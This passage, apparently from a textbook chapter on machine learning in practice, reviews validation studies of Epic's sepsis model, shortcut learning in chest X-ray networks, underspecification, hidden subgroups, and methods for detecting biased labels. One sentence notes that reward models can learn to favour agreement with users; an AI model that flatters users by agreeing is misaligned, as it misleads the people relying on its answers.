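Since 2018, hospitals have used Epic Systems' sepsis model on patients unlike those in its training data. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's patient-record software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

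*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study from the University of Michigan, tested a sepsis model's scores on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

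Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply. The company pointed to those 183 patients and said the model was meant to find cases that others might miss. It also argued that each health system has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. That argument is fair for the 67%, which depends on the cut-off, but not for the AUC, which covers every cut-off.

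The change of hospital may not explain the drop in AUC, because the definition of sepsis had changed too. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the discrepancy to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores calculated after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had answered a different question.

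A separate comparison of nine hospitals in one network found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

### The pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because too many were spurious. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) investigated whether other hospitals had seen a similar surge by comparing the three weeks before each health system's first case of COVID-19 with the three weeks after. Total alerts per day rose by 43% (Jercich, *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*), while the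 number of patients in hospital fell by 35% (EHRIntelligence). These figures imply about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

The model may have raised more alerts without becoming less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which removed many healthier patients and left sicker ones. A model can respond correctly to this covariate shift by raising more alerts. COVID-19 could also have caused a concept shift if it produced the warning signs of sepsis in patients who did not have it. The study did not check which patients had sepsis, so its alert counts are consistent with either explanation. Later researchers cite work in which the model ranked patients about as well among those with COVID-19 as among those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. This suggests that much of the surge came from sicker patients, but the alerts could still have been too frequent for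 nurses to handle.

### Predictions made after clinicians had acted

A sepsis warning is most useful for patients whom no clinician yet suspects of having sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well the original model worked for such patients. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time and repeated the test for three different cutoffs.

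| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. (This is an example of a shortcut, which the next section explains.)

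Some of the drop occurs simply because records contain less information early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This was a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so sparse early data may explain more than half of the drop in Epic's model.

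The alerts could still help in practice. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a study in which patients got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, but Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement. An alert can speed up treatment even if it only reminds a busy doctor of something the record already suggests.

Better labels may also come too late to guide treatment. Many sepsis models use Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met that definition.

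### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after they had tuned the revised model and begun using it. On the same patients, the original model had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The revised model did better at every site, with results in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

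| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Emory's cut-off of 37 would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases at Michigan. If these hospitals had differed only in their base rates and used an identical model, the same cut-off would have caught 60% of cases at each of them. Some of the variation between hospitals may come from local tuning, since each site used a slightly different model.

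The rarity of sepsis lowers the model's precision. After exclusions, 1.8% of MetroHealth's visits and 6.4% of Oregon's involved sepsis. If MetroHealth had Oregon's base rate and the model's error rates stayed the same, the odds that a flagged patient had sepsis would be about 3.7 times as high, and 48% of flagged patients would have it instead of 20%. Oregon's actual figure was 26%, so the model also had more trouble distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it there. Wong and colleagues note that the model did best where more of the sepsis began before patients reached the wards. They suspect that it is better at recognising infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital.

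The study excluded 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores in that situation. The alerts may also have influenced the labels, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

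Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the influence of alerts by testing scores that clinicians never saw. Their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluates the revised model without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When they used one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86. They took the highest score in the 8 hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When they checked throughout each stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next 8 hours, the average AUC was only 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

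Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay with sepsis was 6.8 days. Short stays leave little time for a false alarm, which makes the model look more accurate in a test with one score per stay. Many hospitals also mute alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an 8-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones.

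The model also performed worse among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.75 in this group, compared with 0.86 overall, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis. Local tuning might improve these results. Tuttle and colleagues cite a test of a locally trained version in a different hospital system, where the AUC for repeated predictions was 0.84. Because the patients were also different, the difference between 0.62 and 0.84 reflects the change of patients as well as the tuning.

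## How models come to rely on rules nobody specified

A shortcut is a learned rule that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold when the model is in use. Earlier sections described several, such as predicting sepsis from antibiotic orders in the Epic model, predicting arrest from neighbourhood, and, in reward models, favouring agreement because users are usually right. In each case, the way people collected the data tied a feature to the label. Using the feature lowers the average loss, so training favours models that use it. The held-out records come from the same collection, so the feature also predicts their labels and raises the test score.

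### The hospital as a sign of pneumonia

Suppose researchers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 34% show pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 1% do. Suppose also that a model uses no information about the lungs and scores every X-ray from A above every X-ray from B.

1. A has 340 films with pneumonia and 660 without. B has 10 and 990.
2. There are 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 ways to pair a film with pneumonia and a film without.
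3. In 340 × 990 = 336,600 pairs, the film with pneumonia comes from A and the other from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
4. In 10 × 660 = 6,600 pairs it is the other way round, and the model is wrong.
5. In the remaining 234,300 pairs, both films come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count as half right.
6. The AUC is (336,600 + 117,150) / 577,500 = 0.79.

Inside either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

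A model that can detect signs of pneumonia in the lungs still predicts more accurately if it can also identify the hospital. Before looking at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are 340/660 = 0.52 in A and 10/990 = 0.01 in B. Suppose a certain shadow is five times as common in films with pneumonia as in films without. A patient whose film shows the shadow then has a 72% risk of pneumonia in A and a 5% risk in B. Both figures are right for these hospitals, and a model that gave the same score to films with the shadow from both would have a higher loss. But if a third hospital has patients like B's and films that look like A's, the model will give a patient with the shadow a score of 72% when the risk is 5%.

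In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested for this with 158,323 chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on X-rays from other patients. The table gives the AUCs.

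| Training films | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Ranking the pooled test films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This is higher than the 0.79 in the example mainly because NIH supplied almost three quarters of the test films.

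Pooling does not seem to have made the network worse. The network trained on both hospitals did about as well at each one as the network trained only there, and it had the highest AUC in Indiana, although only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia. Pooling mainly made the test misleading, because a hospital that bought the network for its AUC of 0.93 would get an AUC closer to 0.8.

In another experiment, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test films and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana films. The rise is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall could be, because each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about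 0.09.

Another network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, because hospitals use different markers. Covering the markers would not have been enough, because other parts of the image also differed between hospitals. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average.

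Using films from a single hospital doesn't rule out the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test films. The pneumonia rate was 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's films with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the films afterwards.

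Some of the gap between 34% and 1% may come from the labels. At Mount Sinai, a film was labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A model can learn a shortcut from a difference in labelling just as it can from a difference in how common the illness is.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another, so any feature that identified the source also predicted the disease perfectly in their data.

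DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this design. They combined 408 COVID-19-positive films, taken from scientific papers and websites, with NIH's 112,120 negative films. Networks trained on these data did well on held-out films but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia films also did badly on the first dataset, even though Valencia's positive and negative films came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem, and it remained when the researchers counted Valencia films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

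DeGrave and colleagues edited films to find out what the networks used. When they swapped the left–right markers between a film with COVID-19 and one without, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and no more than four had a larger effect on either film. In another film, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual films, so they don't establish how strong the effect usually is.

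Testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative films in both datasets, so a network could also use it in Valencia. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion is less certain because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared in Valencia, but not how much of the rest depended on shortcuts.

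### Pneumonia and asthma

A model can learn a shortcut even when every label is accurate. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

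The records supported this rule. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. The models had therefore learned

P(death | asthma, usual care),

while the hospitals needed

P(death | asthma, treatment at home).

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die under usual care, but 20% would die if sent home. A model trained on records of usual care would predict a 5% risk for these patients, and the prediction would match held-out records. If a hospital then sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, 15 more of every 100 patients with asthma would die.

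Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Like the networks, the regression model had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see the weight for asthma and change it. They also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, but couldn't tell what other dangerous rules the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, a network might have rated them as low risk.

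Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 patients from the project with a more flexible model that people can still read:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can inspect, and a few extra terms cover pairs of inputs. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not make it less accurate here. The model had the same asthma rule. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, probably for similar reasons, and these patterns had gone unnoticed in the original project.

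A readable model is only useful if somebody recognises the bad rule. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew it was wrong, but they could miss a false rule that sounds plausible. Repairing the model also takes outside knowledge. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, but cannot tell from records of patients under usual care how high it should be. Deleting the asthma column may not work either, since wheezing could stand in for asthma, as pronouns did for gender in the admissions files. Because the rule holds in the records, removing it will tend to lower the model's score on held-out data.

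### When chance chooses the rule

In the pooled X-rays, knowing the hospital lowered the loss, so training favored models that used this information. In other cases, several rules fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with similar held-out scores. These models may still behave differently in use.

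Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Here it is with invented numbers:

1. If β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.
2. If β = 0.7 and D = 2, the growth rate is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
3. Both versions therefore fit the first weeks of data equally well.
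4. In the first version, each person infects 0.3 × 10 = 3 others, and about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak.
5. In the second, each person infects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 others, and the peak is about 4.5%.

Fitting returns one of these pairs, or another with the same growth rate, depending on the value of D where the search starts.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in much larger models. They trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease ten times, changing only the random numbers at the start of the last stage of training. The ten networks' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different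 calibration on the new one.

In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' test scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. How strongly a version relied on gender stereotypes thus depended partly on the random numbers used in training.

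Chance does not explain every failure in new conditions. Fifty networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, averaged 75.9% accuracy on its test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, they averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Their accuracy varied so little that choosing the best network would hardly have helped.

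The remedy depends on why the model learned the rule. If it learned the rule by chance, the developer can train several models and keep the one that does best on unfamiliar cases, often without losing held-out accuracy. If the rule improves the held-out score, a model retrained on the same data will usually learn it again.

### Hidden subgroups within a label

A label such as "collapsed lung" covers different kinds of cases, and a model may recognise only some of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on the NIH films that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

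The researchers labelled the drains and tested again. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. The network was worse at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

A model can also do worse on a subgroup without having learned a shortcut. Another network found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, probably because the signs were faint and there were few examples.

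One way to find such subgroups is to list and label them in advance, but this misses any that nobody thinks of. Reviewing errors, as the radiologist did, depends on the reviewer spotting a pattern, and rare subgroups are easy to overlook. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering. An algorithm groups test cases by the numbers inside the network, and people then examine the groups with high error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. For bone X-rays, it barely separated images with metal implants from the rest (29% and 26%).

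*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training tends to make networks ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, so the numbers inside the network may not contain the difference that defines the subgroup. The paper adds that error rates by age, sex or other recorded attributes cannot reveal failures caused by unrecorded image properties.

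### Testing for shortcuts and suppressing them

Each test for shortcuts misses some of them. Testing at a new hospital exposes local shortcuts, such as the style of a marker, but can miss a model's reliance on chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. Editing a feature gives direct evidence that a model uses it, but somebody has to suspect that feature first. Readable models suit tables with a few dozen inputs better than images with thousands of pixels. For images, researchers can draw heat maps of the regions that influenced a prediction. DeGrave and colleagues used these maps to find that models relied on markers and shoulders, although Zech and colleagues call such methods inexact.

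If developers know which unintended feature a model might use, they can balance the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. When Zech and colleagues equalized the pneumonia rate in the data from both hospitals, the hospital no longer helped predict pneumonia, and the AUC was nearly the same on the pooled films as on those from Indiana. Balancing means discarding or reweighting records, and it requires examples of every combination of feature and label. The COVID-19 datasets could not be balanced because they had no negative films from the source of the positive ones.

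Another approach is to hide everything outside the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study in which Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the films. Their results still differed between databases, which is unsurprising if most regions of a film reveal its origin, as they did at NIH.

Developers can also change the training objective. GroupDRO minimises the average loss for the group on which the model does worst, instead of the average loss over all examples. Suppose 80 of 100 collapsed lungs have a drain. A model that detects only drains finds 80 cases, while a model that reads the lungs finds 75% of the cases with drains and 75% of those without, for a total of 75. The drain detector has the better average but finds none of the untreated cases, so the other model would do better under GroupDRO. *Beyond Metadata*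 (2026) points out that GroupDRO and related methods assume that developers know the groups or can approximate them. In this example, nobody could have identified the untreated cases as a relevant group before the radiologist noticed the drains.

### Large pretrained models

The X-ray networks of 2018 and 2020 were small by current standards. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models trained on more varied data rely on shortcuts less. The researchers used 194 public models that match images to descriptions, without training them further. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

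In one test, models had to identify the hair colour of celebrities in photographs, and could use gender as a shortcut because few of the blond people were men. In another, they had to classify cars as urban or country types. The researchers had pasted each car onto an urban or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so the background and the object were both possible shortcuts. For both tests, they measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst, for example country cars next to a traffic light on an urban background. The table gives the rank correlation between this accuracy and other properties of the models (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order).

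| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, one shortcut | Worst group, two shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but size had almost no relation to accuracy when there were two shortcuts. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83% to 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on the cars. Guessing would give 50%, so the shortcuts must have led the first model to wrong answers.

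Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model's worst-group accuracy on the cars was 4.2 points lower on average, but the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. This is better evidence that size doesn't help than that it hurts.

The training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, which is too strong because the two sets of models also differed in design. However, comparisons between models of the same design also favored filtering.

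Models that answer questions about images have similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the strongest often relied on shortcuts. Extra training on artificial examples improved their answers on patterns they had not seen but lowered their overall performance. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such models reporting objects that are absent from an image because those objects usually appear with that background. The 2025 tests do not cover the latest models, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that making models larger will be enough to solve the problem.

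### Is a shortcut harmless while the correlation holds?

Sometimes a rule that predicts well is useful whatever its origin, and only needs replacing once the correlation breaks. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, and under that care asthma does lower the risk.

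In the hospital case, the reply fails because acting on the prediction would break the correlation between asthma and survival. Patients with asthma survived because doctors treated them as high-risk. If doctors had used the model to send them home, the rule would have become false without any change in the disease or the patients, and the first sign would have been extra deaths.

Even if the correlation with chest drains lasted for decades, the network would be unsuitable for an emergency department. Patients arrive there without drains, so the relevant AUC is closer to 0.77 than to 0.87. The correlation holds across all the hospital's films, but not among the patients a doctor still needs to diagnose.

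Even a correct and stable shortcut may give users no new information. A model that recognises the hospital gives accurate average risks for Mount Sinai and NIH, but this doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which of two patients to examine first, because both are at the same hospital.

The insurer avoids these problems because its forecast doesn't affect anyone's treatment and covers the same mix of patients as its records. The forecast still depends on how hospitals treat patients. If they stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, the forecast would become too low, and the insurer would find out only when the deaths appeared in its records.

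## How to find out that labels are biased

The remedies for shortcuts take the labels as correct. It is harder to check the labels themselves, because a dataset can look exactly the same whether they are biased or accurate. Suppose a health service's files list diabetes for 60 of the 1,000 patients at its East clinic. There are two possible explanations:

1. Sixty patients have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed all of them.
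2. A hundred patients have diabetes, and doctors have missed 40 of them at random.

If doctors miss 40% of cases among every kind of patient, then for patients with inputs x,

P(Y′ = 1 | x) = 0.6 × P(Y = 1 | x).

If the files miss two in every five cases, a kind of patient with a recorded rate of 3% has a true rate of 5%. If the files are complete, the true rate is 3%. Both explanations fit every recorded rate in the files, so an algorithm that has only the files must give the same answer either way.

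An added assumption can settle whether the labels are biased. Suppose doctors know that a certain combination of symptoms always means diabetes, and East's files list diabetes for only 60% of the patients who have that combination. If doctors miss the same 40% of all diabetes cases at East, the 6% rate in the files implies a true rate of 10%. Someone might instead assume that East has the same true rate as the West clinic, where the files list 10%, but whether the clinics really differ may be what is in dispute. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

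### Random audits

New information is safer than an assumption, and the best source is a random audit. The health service picks East patients by lottery, whatever their symptoms or their score from any model, and gives each a blood test. The sample needs to be large enough to separate 6% from 10%:

1. Test 320 patients.
2. If the true rate is 6%, expect about 19 cases, with a standard deviation of 4.2.
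3. If it is 10%, expect 32, with a standard deviation of 5.4.
4. Conclude that the files are incomplete if the tests find 28 cases or more.
5. This rule raises a false alarm about 3% of the time when the files are complete, and detects the problem about 80% of the time when the true rate is 10%.

Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 450 patients, and separating 6% from 8% takes about 1,200.

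The audit can be much smaller if the health service matches the test results with the files. If doctors have missed 40 cases, 40 of the 940 patients without a diagnosis (4.3%) have diabetes, and testing 70 of the 940 at random would find at least one missed case about 95% of the time. If the files are complete, none of the 940 have diabetes. The test must be very accurate, because a 2% false positive rate would produce one or two apparent missed cases among 70 patients even if the files were complete.

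Detecting missed cases takes fewer patients than estimating how many there are. In a sample of 320 people, about 32 would have diabetes, and about 19 of those would have a diagnosis on file. The estimated share of cases on file would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. This estimate is too rough to correct a model's predictions, but the 13 missed patients may have something in common that suggests why they were missed.

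An audit must use a better measure than the one it checks. If the clinic sent its sample back to the same doctors for an ordinary consultation, they would probably miss many of the same cases. Refusals can also make a random sample unrepresentative, because people who avoid doctors may also decline the blood test. Investigators who know people's scores may look harder at those with high scores, so it is better to hide the scores from them.

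Audits avoid most of the cost of random lending because they leave the original decisions alone. For the same reason, they can't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They work for outcomes that already exist but that nobody has recorded, such as an undiagnosed illness or an undetected fraud. (The section on welfare fraud models describes a random control group in Britain.)

### A second measure of the same outcome

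If an audit is too expensive, the designer can check whether the files contain another measure of the condition and compare it across groups with equal predicted scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. Suppose hospitals measure blood sugar before every operation. Among surgical patients with a predicted diabetes risk of 6%, 6% of those from West have high blood sugar, but 10% of those from East do. This suggests that the diagnoses at East are incomplete.

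The second measure must not share the first one's errors. Insulin prescriptions would be useless here, because patients without a diagnosis don't get them. Surgical patients may also differ from the clinic's other patients, so the comparison is weaker than an audit. But it takes little work, and Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and compare them before choosing one.

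### Relabelling by several experts

A designer can ask several experts to relabel a sample of X-rays, essays or online comments. The experts should work separately, without seeing the original label, the model's score or, where possible, the patient's or writer's group.

Designers usually summarise the results with an agreement statistic. Plain agreement is misleading for rare outcomes. Two radiologists who each marked a random 5% of films as showing a tumour would agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

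κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 0 when experts agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show a tumour. Two radiologists each find 80 of the 100, independently of each other, and raise no false alarms. Both find the same 64 tumours, and each finds 16 that the other misses. They agree on 96.8% of films and would agree on 85.3% by chance, so κ is 0.78. Now suppose two other radiologists learned from the same textbook to ignore a certain faint shadow. Both find the same 60 tumours, miss the same 40, and raise no false alarms. Their κ is 1, although each misses twice as many tumours as either radiologist in the first pair.

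If experts' errors are independent, you can use their disagreements to estimate how many cases they missed. In the example, the second radiologist found 64 of the first one's 80 tumours (80%), so her own 80 tumours are probably 80% of the total, for a total of 80/0.8 = 100. For the radiologists who shared a textbook, the same calculation gives 60/1 = 60, so they appear to have missed nothing.

Disagreement between experts is good evidence of labeling errors, but agreement does little to rule them out. Choosing experts with different training helps, and correspondence experiments can reveal a prejudice that they all share. But no number of experts can recover information that the file lacks, such as the blood sugar of a patient who never had a blood test.

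### Comparing decision-makers

Suppose the East clinic assigns patients to doctors by rota, so each doctor sees the same mix. If one doctor diagnoses diabetes in 6% of patients and another in 10%, at least one is making mistakes. If doctors miss cases but never diagnose diabetes in people who don't have it, the true rate is at least 10%. Contraction uses the same kind of variation between judges to test a model.

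Comparing doctors' diagnosis rates requires no extra tests, but patients must be randomly assigned to doctors, and there must be enough of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6% and 10%, each doctor must have seen about 720 patients. The comparison can't show which doctor is right without an assumption about the direction of their errors. It also can't reveal errors that all the doctors share, because if they all miss the same 40% of cases, their rates will match.

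### Methods that search the data alone

The impossibility example shows that any method for finding wrong labels without collecting new data must rely on an assumption. This is easiest to see in *confident learning*, which looks for records whose label conflicts with what a model predicts from similar records. Suppose 100 patients at East have strong symptoms, and 60 of them have a diagnosis. The other 900 patients have neither strong symptoms nor a diagnosis.

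1. Train a model on part of the files, predict the rest, and rotate until every patient has a prediction from a model that never saw their label. Patients with strong symptoms get about 60%, and everyone else gets 0%.
2. Average the predicted chance of diabetes among the patients with a diagnosis. This gives a threshold of 60%.
3. Find patients without a diagnosis whose predicted chance reaches the threshold. These are the 40 others with strong symptoms.
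4. Treat their labels as probable errors.

If strong symptoms always mean diabetes, the method has found all 40 missed cases. If only 60% of people with those symptoms have diabetes, it has wrongly flagged 40 correct records. The method assumes that people with similar records mostly have the same true outcome, and that wrong labels are scattered among them.

The second part of that assumption fails for many kinds of label bias. Suppose the 40 patients whom doctors missed are the ones who need an interpreter, and their files record this. The model then predicts 100% for patients with strong symptoms who speak the local language and 0% for those who need an interpreter. The threshold rises to 100% and the method flags nobody. A more consistent bias is easier for the model to learn, so it is harder for this method to find.

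*Influence functions* search for training records that cause a model's mistakes. One can measure a record's effect by deleting it and retraining the model, but this would take thousands of training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. For training case j and test case k, the score is

−∇L(k) · H⁻¹ ∇L(j).

∇L(j) and ∇L(k) describe how the losses on cases j and k would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained model. A positive score means that giving j more weight would increase the loss on k, so j may be mislabeled.

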